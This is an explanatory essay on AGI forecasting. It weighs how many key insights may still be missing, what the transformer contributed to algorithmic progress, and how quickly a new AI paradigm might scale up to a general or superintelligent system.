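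Other definitions of an attempt give a higher probability of AGI by 2036. If an attempt is a 1% increase in the total research done so far, the central estimate rises to 8%, because many such increases fit into a year when the field is growing fast. Counting increases in the computing power of the largest AI system gives 15%. Davidson averaged the results from all three definitions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and reached 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

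Davidson also modelled AGI as a set of separate tasks that researchers must all complete. When he held the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed, adding tasks raised the chance of AGI by 2036, from 4.2% with one task to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Having many tasks makes success in the first decades nearly impossible, so more of the probability has to fall later. He also assumed only that at least one task remains, so the other 99 could already be complete. He got a similar result when the tasks had to be completed in sequence. A list of everything AGI requires is therefore no evidence of a long wait unless it also shows how many items remain.

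The model's main weakness, which Davidson himself acknowledges, is that it ignores any evidence of how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term figures too high, because AI systems were then so far from AGI. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance of it arriving by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. In 2026 the same omission makes the near-term figures too low. Even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an AI does not change them, because the model takes into account only whether AGI exists.

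Under most changes to its inputs, the model still implies that decades of failure are weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. Davidson found that those failures alone could not push the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. Anyone with a lower figure must have thought before the research began that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

Epoch AI's staff put the most trust, 50%, in a different kind of model, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". It estimated how much computing power training a human-level system would take and when somebody could afford it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces this approach from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted AGI for 2010, to Cotra's median of 2050 and a later model by Davidson that adds the automation of AI research. Cotra treated better algorithms as equivalent to extra computing power.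 That works for ideas that reduce the computing power needed for training, but not for an insight that no amount of computing power could replace, so anyone who uses such a model in effect sets *k* to zero.

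## Whether one or two insights are missing, or many

How long AGI will take depends on the number of missing insights more than on almost anything else a forecaster has to guess. Published guesses range from none to many, and the people making them don't all mean the same thing by "insight".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on making powerful AI safe since 2001, gave the best-known guess in a 2023 TED talk. He said AI smarter than humanity would arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers," but called this a wild guess. He was talking about superintelligence, which is a higher bar than AGI, so AGI could need fewer breakthroughs.

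Some heads of AI companies talk as if no insights are missing. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Dario Amodei expected AI to do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AI was already starting to pass the human level. Forecasts that short leave little time to find a new idea. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, disagreed and called current systems "nowhere near" AGI, by which he means a system with every cognitive ability people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. But he thought reaching it might take only "one or two more breakthroughs."

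A few months later, Hassabis was almost certain that today's methods would be part of the final design and gave even odds that it would need one or two more breakthroughs, according to *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026), a Chinese summary of two of his interviews. In January 2026 he expected AGI in five to ten years, but by October he expected it in two to three, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Any missing breakthrough would have to come very soon to fit the later forecast.

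Yann LeCun wants to replace LLMs altogether. He told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that they are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He thinks they lack a world model, meaning an ability to predict the consequences of an action before taking it. His alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). An LLM predicts the next word, and some video models predict the next frame pixel by pixel. JEPA instead builds an internal representation of a scene and predicts within it, at the level of objects and concepts. LeCun presents this as one change of direction, but a working version might need several further ideas.

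Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, does not say how many insights are missing. *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (Patel, 2025) quotes him as saying that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and calling this "a very fundamental thing." He divides recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). So he thinks progress again depends on new ideas, though perhaps on only one deep idea.

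Thane Ruthenis, who holds that LLMs lack fluid intelligence, expects the missing advance to be about as large as the step from fully connected networks to transformers, and smaller than the step from hand-written symbolic AI to deep learning. (A fully connected network is the simplest kind, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.) He argues that gradient descent is a general way to generate software automatically, and efficient enough to produce programs that approach the brain in complexity. He concludes that some architecture trained this way should be generally intelligent, and that researchers only have to find it.

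Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Robin Hanson both think many insights are missing, but they expect different kinds. Benson-Tilsen expects a number of significant ideas, some of them hard, any of which could hold up the field for a long time. Hanson expects a great many small improvements, none of them a breakthrough. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, took a view similar to Hanson's in a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, arguing that past innovation, including in computer science, has not been so "concentrated and lumpy" that the law of large numbers fails as a first approximation.

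The law of large numbers matters here because many small waits add up to a predictable total. If AGI needs *N* improvements in sequence, and each takes a random time with mean *m* at a constant rate, then

average total wait = N · m

standard deviation = √N · m

If AGI requires N more insights, the uncertainty about when the last one will arrive is 1/√N of the average wait. That is 100% for one big insight and 10% for a hundred small ones. Someone who agrees with Hanson that many small insights are missing can therefore trust a trend line, while someone who agrees with Ruthenis that few are missing should expect the trend to be a poor guide to when the last one will arrive.

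### Gaps are not insights

In the same talk where he guessed that one or two breakthroughs were still needed, Hassabis named at least four gaps: learning from a few examples, learning continually, long-term memory, and reasoning and planning. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes an earlier interview in which he listed reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory, and said that systems of the time lacked "quite a few capabilities". His list in April 2026 included continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

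Four gaps might require only two breakthroughs, because one idea can close several gaps. A method that let a model learn from a few examples and retain what it learned would close the first two gaps and much of the third. But closing one gap can also take several ideas. Reasoning was on Hassabis's earlier list and is still there, although models have become far better at it since.

This makes it risky to infer the number of missing insights from the number of weaknesses. Sceptics often do so when they present five or six missing abilities as separate obstacles. It is equally risky to assume that all the weaknesses have one cause.

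People also change the unit they use when they estimate how much is missing. One developer who tests LLMs professionally once put AGI four or five breakthroughs away. A year later, reasoning models had supplied one, which should have left three or four. The developer instead estimated that about one more breakthrough might close half the remaining distance. The two estimates can't be compared, because nobody knows how many breakthroughs the other half would take.

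### Nine components out of ten

Ruthenis argues by analogy that one missing piece need not mean a long wait. If a technology needs ten components and engineers have worked out nine of them over several decades, it would be odd to call the technology distant because they had made "zero progress" on the tenth. He was answering the objection that if LLMs have no fluid intelligence at all, they cannot have brought AGI any closer.

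He adds that the nine components make the tenth easier. Before deep learning, researchers might have needed a complete formal theory of cognition to write a general intelligence by hand. Now a small addition to how they train transformers might be enough, and someone could try it on a hunch without understanding why it works.

The analogy answers the objection, because a field can come much closer to AGI without improving at all on the ability that is still missing. But it may not show that AGI is *close*. The person Ruthenis was arguing with raised several doubts: the last component might be much harder than the others, it might turn out to consist of many components, and the pace at which engineers found the first nine might have been slowing down.

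The first doubt has force even if no component is harder than any other. Suppose researchers look for all ten at once, and each takes an average time *m* to find, at a constant rate. The average time to find them all is

m × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 2.93m

The final term, *m*, is the wait for the last component, so when nine of the ten are done, only about two-thirds of the time has passed. If some components are harder than others, the last one is likely to be hard, and the share of time remaining is larger still.

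The analogy also assumes that somebody has a parts list. An engineer who knows that a machine has ten components can see that one is missing, but AI researchers have no such list and have to infer how much remains from what current systems can do. Ruthenis made that inference by inviting people to look at GPT-4 with fresh eyes and ask whether it didn't seem close to AGI. The reply was that GPT-4 seemed close because it seemed to have some fluid intelligence already, and that if it had none, the impression was not reliable. Ruthenis has less reason than most people to trust that impression, because his own theory is that a large enough stock of learned routines will look like general intelligence without being it.

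### How many insights the transformer was

Yudkowsky and Ruthenis both use the transformer as their unit of insight, so it matters how many ideas it contained. Attention had been in use for about three years before the transformer, and other researchers had tried self-attention, in which the words of a text attend to one another. The 2017 transformer removed recurrence, but it also ran several attention operations side by side and scaled their scores, and these smaller changes probably mattered a good deal to the results.

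The count also depends on the starting point. The transformer looks about one insight away from the recurrent networks of 2016, but four or five away from those of 2010. Ruthenis starts even further back, from fully connected networks without recurrence, so his one advance could easily be larger than Yudkowsky's two.

Hindsight makes it even harder to count insights. Ruthenis later looked for the single improvement that had contributed most to modern LLMs. His best guess was the context window, because it means a model doesn't have to predict which details of a text it will need. That description makes a decade of research sound like one idea, though researchers developed it piece by piece.

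The breakthrough behind reasoning models is also hard to date. OpenAI had a prototype of the method by November 2023, about ten months before it released o1. An outsider counting breakthroughs would have dated this one to September 2024, and might have described the months before as a lull.

### What the transformer was worth

Researchers usually measure an improvement by the computing power it saves, which avoids some of these arguments about words. The compute-equivalent gain is the amount of computation used to train the old design divided by the amount the new design needs to reach the same accuracy. A gain of 10 means the new design needs a tenth as much.

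Ho and colleagues, working with Epoch AI, estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They attributed a factor of 60 to the switch from LSTMs, an improved type of recurrent network introduced in 1997, to transformers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain by training small networks with and without particular improvements. They tested activation functions, ways of marking position, normalisation, learning schedules and optimisers. Each made training less than twice as efficient. The gains also overlapped, so the modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, rather than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains together.

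The transformer turned out to be different in kind from the smaller improvements, because its advantage grew with size. For both designs, the part of the error that training can remove falls as a power of the computing power:

error = floor + a · C^(−α)

The exponent α is larger for transformers than for LSTMs, so the two curves move apart, and the gain is not one number but a function of *C*:

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α_LSTM/α_transformer)

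The growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues report imply that this exponent is about 0.35, so a hundredfold increase in computing power multiplies the transformer's advantage by about five. The measured value of the same invention therefore depends heavily on how much computing power is used in the comparison.

| Basis of the comparison | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|
| Recalculated from the translation results in the 2017 paper | none to over 300× |
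| Small models, lower accuracy | 7.9× |
| Small models, higher accuracy | 29× |
| Ho and colleagues' estimate | 60× |
| Computing power typical of 2017 | 77× |
| Computing power typical of 2023 | 352× |

The range in the first row comes from a sceptical reader of the 2017 paper, who found that the answer depended on the method of calculation and differed greatly between French and German.

At the 2023 level, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of about 3,360. The transformer supplied 352 of that. A better rule for dividing computing power between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, supplied another 3.7, and everything else they measured supplied 2.6. Since these factors multiply, shares have to be calculated on their logarithms:

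transformer's share = ln 352 / ln 3,360 ≈ 72%

They conclude that progress has consisted of long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture, and that future progress may also depend on new architectures. This is the best quantitative evidence for the view that a few big insights matter most.

The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation, though, because the largest network they trained had 29 million weights. When they varied the difference between the exponents by 25% either way, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling together still accounted for most of the gain. They also concede that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as thoroughly as large transformers, and that better tuning might narrow the gap. The study also treats the switch to transformers as a single step. If that step combined four or five ideas, then 72% is the share of the whole group, and Benson-Tilsen could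 cite it as easily as Yudkowsky could.

Other estimates give the transformer a smaller share of the progress. On Ho and colleagues' figures, a factor of 60 out of 22,000 is a 41% share on a logarithmic scale. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's guess, one commenter cited a different Epoch AI estimate, that transformers account for 23% of the algorithmic progress since their publication. That would mean the other improvements since 2017 add up to more than three transformers. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, everything else they measured adds up to about four-tenths of one. "Two more breakthroughs the size of transformers" could therefore mean less progress than those other improvements have already produced, or several times as much.

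### A race to train GPT-2

The best example of small gains adding up is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. Contestants race to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy on eight Nvidia H100 chips. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the early history. Andrej Karpathy's code took about 45 minutes in early 2024. Contestants had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025, and to 2 minutes 20 seconds by that autumn. In June 2026 the record fell from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a researcher's post on Backlist (2026). Training is now about 35 times faster than it was with Karpathy's code.

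Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, counted 21 innovations behind the first 15-fold gain. They changed nearly every part of the system, including the optimiser, the attention mechanism, the arithmetic precision and the software library version. If all 21 had helped equally, each would have made training about 14% faster. That is too small to call a breakthrough, but the combined gain was twice the transformer's advantage in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest comparison.

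The recent gains are smaller and take more work. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which AI agents made about 10,000 training runs on a version of the contest that allows changes mainly to the optimiser. They cut the human record of 2,990 training steps to 2,930, a 2% reduction. The gains seem to be running out, although contestants had thought the same about the 3-minute mark, which others broke after about half a year.

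The contest's target accuracy never changes, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. The model that trains in 77 seconds predicts text about as well as the one that took 45 minutes, so the 35-fold speedup produced no new ability.

### Did the error fall suddenly?

Kwa says that a chart of the best language models' error over time shows no sharp drop in 2017, which suggests that the transformer was not a sudden jump. Error is usually measured by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. Perplexity was already falling before transformers, and on Kwa's reading the decline sped up by a factor of less than two, if at all. Even that speedup could be an artefact, because the chart switches measurement methods at about that time.

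Gundlach and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They estimate that the transformer's advantage grew from about 77-fold at 2017 levels of computing power to 352-fold at 2023 levels, so some of the gain arrived gradually as companies spent more on training. But a 77-fold advantage is already large, and their results don't explain why it barely shows on the chart.

The smooth line doesn't show that the field could have managed without transformers. In 2021 one participant in an online debate pointed out that almost nobody had trained a recurrent language model with more than about 100 million weights, because larger ones didn't improve enough to be worthwhile. The participant argued that without transformers, companies would have tried a bigger recurrent network, seen poor results and stopped, and the line would have flattened. Another participant answered that nobody can observe that alternative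 history. Attention was already popular by 2017, so if Vaswani and colleagues hadn't removed the recurrence, somebody else might well have done so soon after.

That reply is probably right about the transformer. More generally, it suggests that once an idea's ingredients are in common use, several people could usually discover it, which is a reason to expect a short wait. That reason doesn't apply to an idea whose ingredients don't exist yet.

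### Gains in efficiency and gains in kind

All these measurements depend on the assumption that the old design could have reached the same result with enough computing power. The gain *f* compares how much computation the old and new designs need for the same performance. If no amount would bring the old design to that level, *f* is infinite or undefined, so even a perfect record of efficiency gains would contain no finite value for an insight that computing power can't replace.

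The tests also measure how well a model predicts text, and a model that could learn a new job over six months might predict the next word no better than one that couldn't. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out important advances, such as training models to follow instructions, which made them far more useful without reducing the computation needed for initial training. They cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would. By that estimate, the change was a smaller advance than the transformer, but it led to systems that prove famous theorems.

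When money is limited, however, efficiency can determine what can be built at all. A method that costs 352 times as much as another may be possible in principle but too expensive for any company. This is one reason people who look at the same history disagree about whether the transformer made new things possible or only made them affordable.

The figures are more useful for judging how researchers search for insights. They support the worry that small experiments can lead researchers to reject a good idea, since even the transformer looks much less valuable at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, though they give no example.

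They also show that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. If a series of ever-larger transformers, each with the same efficient modification, is compared with an LSTM trained on the same computing power, the measured gain rises by 63% a year. The gain stays at about 2 if the comparison is with plain transformers instead. Someone who extended the first trend would forecast rapid algorithmic progress even if nobody had another idea.

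### Jumps against accumulation

The disagreement over how many insights are missing stems from a disagreement about how people invent things. Ruthenis argued in a 2025 exchange with Kwa and others that small changes add up to something qualitatively new only when the search is continuous. Evolution can get from any organism to any other by small changes to DNA, as long as the animals in between can survive. Gradient descent can move between any two programs that a network can represent, as long as the error keeps falling. He said technology has no common material like this that can be changed in small steps. Nobody invented the aeroplane by improving carriages, the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT, or the transformer by gradually modifying fully connected networks.

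Kwa replied that progress needs many independent sources of improvement, each small once people have used up the easy ones, rather than a continuous path through all possible machines. The speedrun has these sources, and the leading laboratories have more, since they can also change the data and the hardware. Others in the exchange objected to Ruthenis's example because nobody went straight from fully connected networks to transformers. One of them offered machine translation as a better example of a jump. In 2014, neural networks began to replace the elaborate hand-designed systems that companies used, and they quickly overtook those systems by working on entirely different principles.

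Ruthenis then restated the argument using the history of the car. Cars replaced horses as the best personal transport, but they were developed through a series of modest steps that did not include the horse. He expects AGI to come in the same way, from a line of research that is now out of favour, and to look gradual only in retrospect.

Kwa agreed that new technologies often come from a different lineage than the ones they replace, but thought the record contradicted Ruthenis's claim that performance jumps when this happens. The cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses. Merchants shipped ice from Maine before there were refrigerators, and the early refrigerators were poor and leaked ammonia into the ice. Of the examples discussed, only rockets seemed to Kwa to be a real discontinuity.

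Ruthenis accepted the distinction, took back part of the argument about continuous paths, and said he had been talking about design all along. He also suggested why the two patterns might go together. A new approach usually starts out promising in theory but bad in practice. People tinker with prototypes and adopt the approach as soon as it is slightly better than the old one. Users then see a smooth improvement even though the underlying design is completely different.

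If that account is correct, neither side can use smooth performance trends to settle how many insights are missing. Kwa's evidence shows that performance will probably not jump, but not that current designs are on the path to AGI, because the trend would look much the same if an unrelated design were about to replace them. Ruthenis's evidence shows that changes of lineage are common, so it is unwise to be confident that nothing is missing, but his examples don't indicate how many ideas the new lineage would need.

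Kwa also proposed that anyone who thinks LLMs lack something essential should write a benchmark that AI systems will not master until somebody supplies the missing innovation. Kwa said that people keep trying this and AI systems keep mastering the benchmarks. A critic answered that this happens because benchmarks favour short tasks with answers that are easy to check, and suggested enrolling a model at a remote university to see whether it could graduate by itself. Kwa agreed that the difficulty of checking was a serious limitation. A test like the critic's would give much better evidence about *k*, but it would be slow, and each year's models might be obsolete before they could finish the degree.

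### What human evolution suggests

Human intelligence is the only general intelligence whose origin anyone can study, and people on every side of this argument appeal to it.

Those who expect gradual progress point out that nobody can name the period in which our ancestors became generally intelligent. Shulman argued that the history of the human brain is not strong evidence of a fundamental new piece of software. Larger brains, together with steady selection for thinking, communication and culture, could explain human intelligence. That would favour a low *k*, possibly zero, with most of the progress coming from scale.

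Ruthenis can answer that evolution had to be gradual, whereas engineers can abandon a design and start again, so we can infer little about their path from biology's. A commenter objected that mutations are discrete steps too, and that if ten thousand developers each try hundreds of small changes, a few of them may find an advance as important as the transformer. The comparison is loose, but it weakens the contrast between evolution and engineering.

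Yudkowsky instead concludes that human intelligence arose in one species and wasn't part of any wider trend. An observer at the dawn of the hominids could have measured how often earlier adaptations had helped animals in many environments at once, or how high various species could fly, but neither would have helped predict that people would leave the atmosphere. By the same reasoning, studies of how smoothly other technologies improved may not apply to AGI. Earlier in the same discussion, Shulman had argued that a giant algorithmic leap with no cruder predecessors, just as AI was starting to speed up AI research, would be a "separate, additional miracle", and that forecasters should consider the scenario less likely for that reason.

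The last step in the evolution of human intelligence was short, which gives some support to the view that only one or two insights are missing. Our lineage separated from that of chimpanzees roughly six or seven million years ago, which is not long for evolution to build many complex new mechanisms from nothing, and our brains are only about three times as large as theirs. Evolution probably made either a few important changes or many minor adjustments to machinery that already worked.

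But that step started from an ape, which could already learn from a few examples, remember what it learned for years and find its way around the physical world. LLMs have different strengths, and apes have several of the abilities on Hassabis's list. The ability to foresee the results of an action, which LeCun considers the main thing missing from LLMs, also evolved long before humans split from chimpanzees. If he is right, some of the ideas AI still needs are behind abilities that evolved in the hundreds of millions of years before apes, so we can't estimate the number of missing ideas from the last six million years.

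## How long it takes to go from an insight to a general system

After the last missing idea for AGI was found, somebody would still have to build a large system around it. This scale-up is the last term, S, in the sum that gives the date of AGI. In the past, it has taken from just over a year to more than twenty years, depending partly on what counts as the start.

| Kind of system | First working idea | Strong system | Years | What filled the interval |
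|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs | Transformer, 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 | Computing power, text, human feedback |
| Image generators | Diffusion, 2015 | DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, 2022 | 7 | Further ideas, captioned pictures |
| Go programs, from the first small networks | Early 1990s | AlphaGo, 2016 | Over 20 | Tree search, deep networks, faster chips |
| Go programs, from deep networks that predict experts' moves | 2014 | AlphaGo, 2016 | Under 2 | Engineering, self-play |

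In the transformer's case, companies spent most of the interval making the same design bigger. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took about 14,000 times as much computation to train as the largest model in the 2017 transformer paper. The main step in the interval's last two years, from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, was training on people's judgements of the model's answers. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He attributes much of the other progress to better data, longer contexts, software tuned to particular chips, and new kinds of training.

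Diffusion took seven years to go from the first method, in 2015, to Stable Diffusion. The 2015 method produced small, rough images, and few people worked on it for the next five years. In 2020 a group at Berkeley simplified the training and produced images about as good as those from the best rival methods. Other researchers then found ways to make the image follow a written description and to run the process on a compressed version of the picture. They also needed a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web. Training the first Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 chip-hours, or 24 days on 256 chips, so a shortage of chips explains only a small part of the seven years. If the later ideas count as insights in their own right, most of those years belong to the wait for insights rather than to the scale-up.

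The small Go networks of the early 1990s played badly. Strong play needed a better tree search, which researchers developed in 2006, and deep networks, which became practical around 2012. Once both existed, a well-funded team combined them quickly. By the end of 2014 deep networks could predict an expert's next move about half the time, and less than a year later AlphaGo beat a professional player.

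### Data centres that already exist

Alexander expects the next paradigm to take less time to develop than the transformer did. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he argues that companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, which they have now done. He thinks that if someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading lab willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

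The chips certainly exist. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, while manufacturers had sold about 20 million worldwide. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at full speed, which is also Erdil's estimate for a human brain. Over twenty years, a brain would perform

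20 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 6.3 × 10^23 operations

At 30% of full speed, OpenAI's chips could together do that much computation in about 20 minutes. A recipe that needed a thousand times as much computation as a brain would take them two weeks. These estimates leave out the failed training runs before the one that works, and a new recipe might be even less efficient, but computing power no longer looks like a reason for a five-year delay.

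Reasoning models are a recent test of the argument, because OpenAI already had large data centres when it developed them. It released o1 about ten months after it had a prototype, compared with five years for the transformer. But reasoning models are LLMs with an extra stage of training, so they could use the existing chips, software and text almost unchanged. A less familiar method might not suit the existing equipment so well.

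A new AI design might need different hardware. When readers raised this with Byrnes in 2025, he answered that GPUs, the chips that run most AI, were originally designed for graphics but now run all sorts of algorithms, and that they only need to be good enough for a new design. One reader agreed but thought that getting an unusual design to run efficiently on GPUs might take years. Another thought that a brain-like network would need a great many long-distance connections, which today's chips handle badly. If new chips were needed, the delay could be long. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade of a chip factory takes about two years and that building a new one takes four to five, which is about as long as it took to get from the transformer to ChatGPT.

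A lack of data could also slow a new recipe down. LLMs learned from text that people had already put online, but a system that learns from experience needs an environment to act in, such as software, a simulated business or a real one. More chips can run more copies of the system at once, but they can't shorten the time it takes to find out whether a restaurant's customers like a new menu. If AGI needs to be able to learn from a few slow, real projects, developers may have to wait for some of those projects to finish before they know whether a recipe works.

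Finally, Alexander's argument depends on a laboratory being willing to test an unproven idea at large scale. Epoch AI describes tight supply and a rise of about 30% in the price of GPU time during 2026, so a large test means turning away paying customers. Small tests are cheaper but can understate a good idea's value, as they did for the transformer in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Epoch AI similarly finds in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the most useful innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese LLM, work best at scale. A laboratory might therefore own all the chips it needs and still take a year or two to use them on the right idea.

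### Byrnes's case for a very short scale-up

Byrnes thinks the scale-up could be even shorter than Alexander suggests. In June 2025 he argued that LLMs will never become AGI, by which he means AI that could, for example, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He expects a different approach, based on how the brain learns, to reach AGI and then become much more capable than people. He guesses that getting from a first impressive version to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years.

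Byrnes's main reason is that he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one algorithm that learns from scratch. The brain's design has to fit into the genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people with that design went on to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that once researchers understand the algorithm, they won't need a separate project for each new ability. A person learns to pilot a new kind of remote-controlled robot by practising for a few hours, and he thinks a brain-like AI would do the same.

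He also expects such a system to need very little computing power, perhaps a thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. That would be about 2 × 10^22 operations, which ten H100s at full speed could perform in a little over three weeks. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could afford to train one.

Byrnes argues that a brain-like system would probably need little extra research to go from seeming useless to being superintelligent. LLMs got close to human level quickly by imitating human text, but a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess, so it would look useless for a long time. The methods that got it to human level would probably take it further, because its developers could then add more neurons, run it faster or make copies that share what they learn. Byrnes thinks any obstacle serious enough to stop it short of superintelligence would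 already have stopped it from doing anything that LLMs couldn't. If researchers did get stuck on the details, they could look for answers in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

However, Byrnes counts his two years from when the new system first does something impressive that LLMs cannot do, and he agrees that most of the work comes before that. The five years from the transformer to ChatGPT start with the original idea, and his interval could be much longer if measured the same way. It also shrinks as LLMs improve, because a new system has to be stronger before anyone notices it. He says the new paradigm will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, so someone can expect an almost instant scale-up and still think that AGI may be decades away.

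### Weak versions first

The fullest objection came from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, who argued that people will have a weak version of the new paradigm before they have a good one. To match top experts, the first version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. Only a company with a very large cluster could train it, and bringing the computation down to the human level would take a good deal of research. Greenblatt expects that somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, and that this will happen more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

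Greenblatt also denied that a simple core means quick progress. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, but researchers took years to make them as good as they are. Developers could also combine the new method with imitation of human text, which would make early versions more useful and progress more gradual.

Byrnes replied that imitation would get in the way. If Bob says something odd, a sensible listener asks what he means, whereas a system trained to imitate would start repeating it. He compared LLMs to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which were decent players until a different method overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison suggests a slower transition than the one Byrnes describes. LLMs would first take over a good share of human work, and the new method would then need a year or two and enormous computing power to surpass the best people.

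The history of Go programs gives some support to each view. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to above the level of the best. But a single run makes progress look faster than it is, and Go programs as a whole took years to cross the human range. Greenblatt estimated that going from a skilled human level to a clearly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation, if the developers choose a suitable model size at each level.

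Another participant argued from evolution against the jump Byrnes expects. Natural selection keeps only changes that help at the time, so if the brain's algorithm contains, say, 20 innovations, each must have been useful before the next one appeared. Researchers might therefore find a few, build a mediocre AGI, and then need years to find the rest. A reader replied that copying a design is different from evolving one. Engineers developed the steam engine through cruder working machines, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. The jump Byrnes expects is more plausible if researchers copy the brain than if they invent a substitute for it.

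In his 2026 essay, Byrnes looks to the history of LLMs for evidence on how much refinement a new paradigm needs. Karpathy's *nanochat*, a program for training a small chatbot, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73, while OpenAI had spent roughly $43,000 on the original seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might break down as

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (software tuning) × 8 (better data) = 600

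If better learning algorithms contributed only the factor of five, then LLM researchers got close to the best version of their method fairly early, and researchers working on a new paradigm might do the same. But Dario Amodei estimated in 2025 that algorithmic progress was cutting the cost of a given result about fourfold a year, which would compound to more than 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects that this estimate counts some hardware gains twice, but he says that he has never trained an LLM and that the analogy is not very strong evidence. His breakdown is a guess made to fit the total, so it shows only that his view is possible.

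Historical evidence supports him less. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds that single advances worth more than ten years of earlier progress are rare in any technology, with only about five confirmed cases when it was written. In response to the argument that intelligence might be one simple algorithm, it notes that people have invented many simple things without causing such jumps. Byrnes accepts that these jumps are rare and gives a few examples of simple ideas that people could have had much earlier, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin.

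Diffusion was a niche method for five years and then took over image generation in two, which fits Byrnes's story better than most of the examples in that debate. But after 2020 it still needed several more ideas, and large teams to develop them. So a quick takeover by an obscure method is believable, though none of the systems in the table is a good precedent for Byrnes's figure of at most 30 person-years.

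### Tyre's two cases

Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, started from Yudkowsky's guess of zero to two more breakthroughs and asked what difference it makes whether the number is zero.

In Tyre's first case, developers can reach AGI just by scaling up current methods. Each generation of models can work more independently than the last, first at the level of an intern, then a senior developer, and eventually a great scientist. This progress could be fast, even taking only months inside one company, but nobody would see a sudden jump.

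In the other case, LLMs lack something that general intelligence needs, perhaps a way to rebuild their concepts as they learn on the job, and someone eventually works out how to add it. Current models already know far more than any person, keep more text in view at once and work much faster, and the first system with the missing piece would have all these advantages too. It could be as crude for its paradigm as GPT-2 was for LLMs and still be the most capable mind on Earth. Tyre thinks the world could go from narrow AI tools to a superintelligence within hours or days.

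The first reply was that Tyre's second case could be gradual too. People usually invent a poor version of a new method, which improves a little on what they had, and then a better one. Reasoning models were arguably the biggest public breakthrough of the preceding year and a half, and they came in gradually. Laboratories also try new ideas on small models first, although progress can look jumpier because they do large training runs only now and then. The person who replied gave about a 10% chance that a breakthrough within a single month would produce very powerful AI from a much lower starting point, and about 40% to a milder version, in which a change of method less than a year old makes progress much faster for a while.

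Reasoning models may be too easy an example. Tyre's case is about a threshold. A system that can do nine-tenths of a scientist's job still needs a person for the rest, so a small improvement that lets it do the whole job could greatly increase what it can do alone. But a crude first version of the missing piece would probably fail often enough to need supervision, which would give people some warning.

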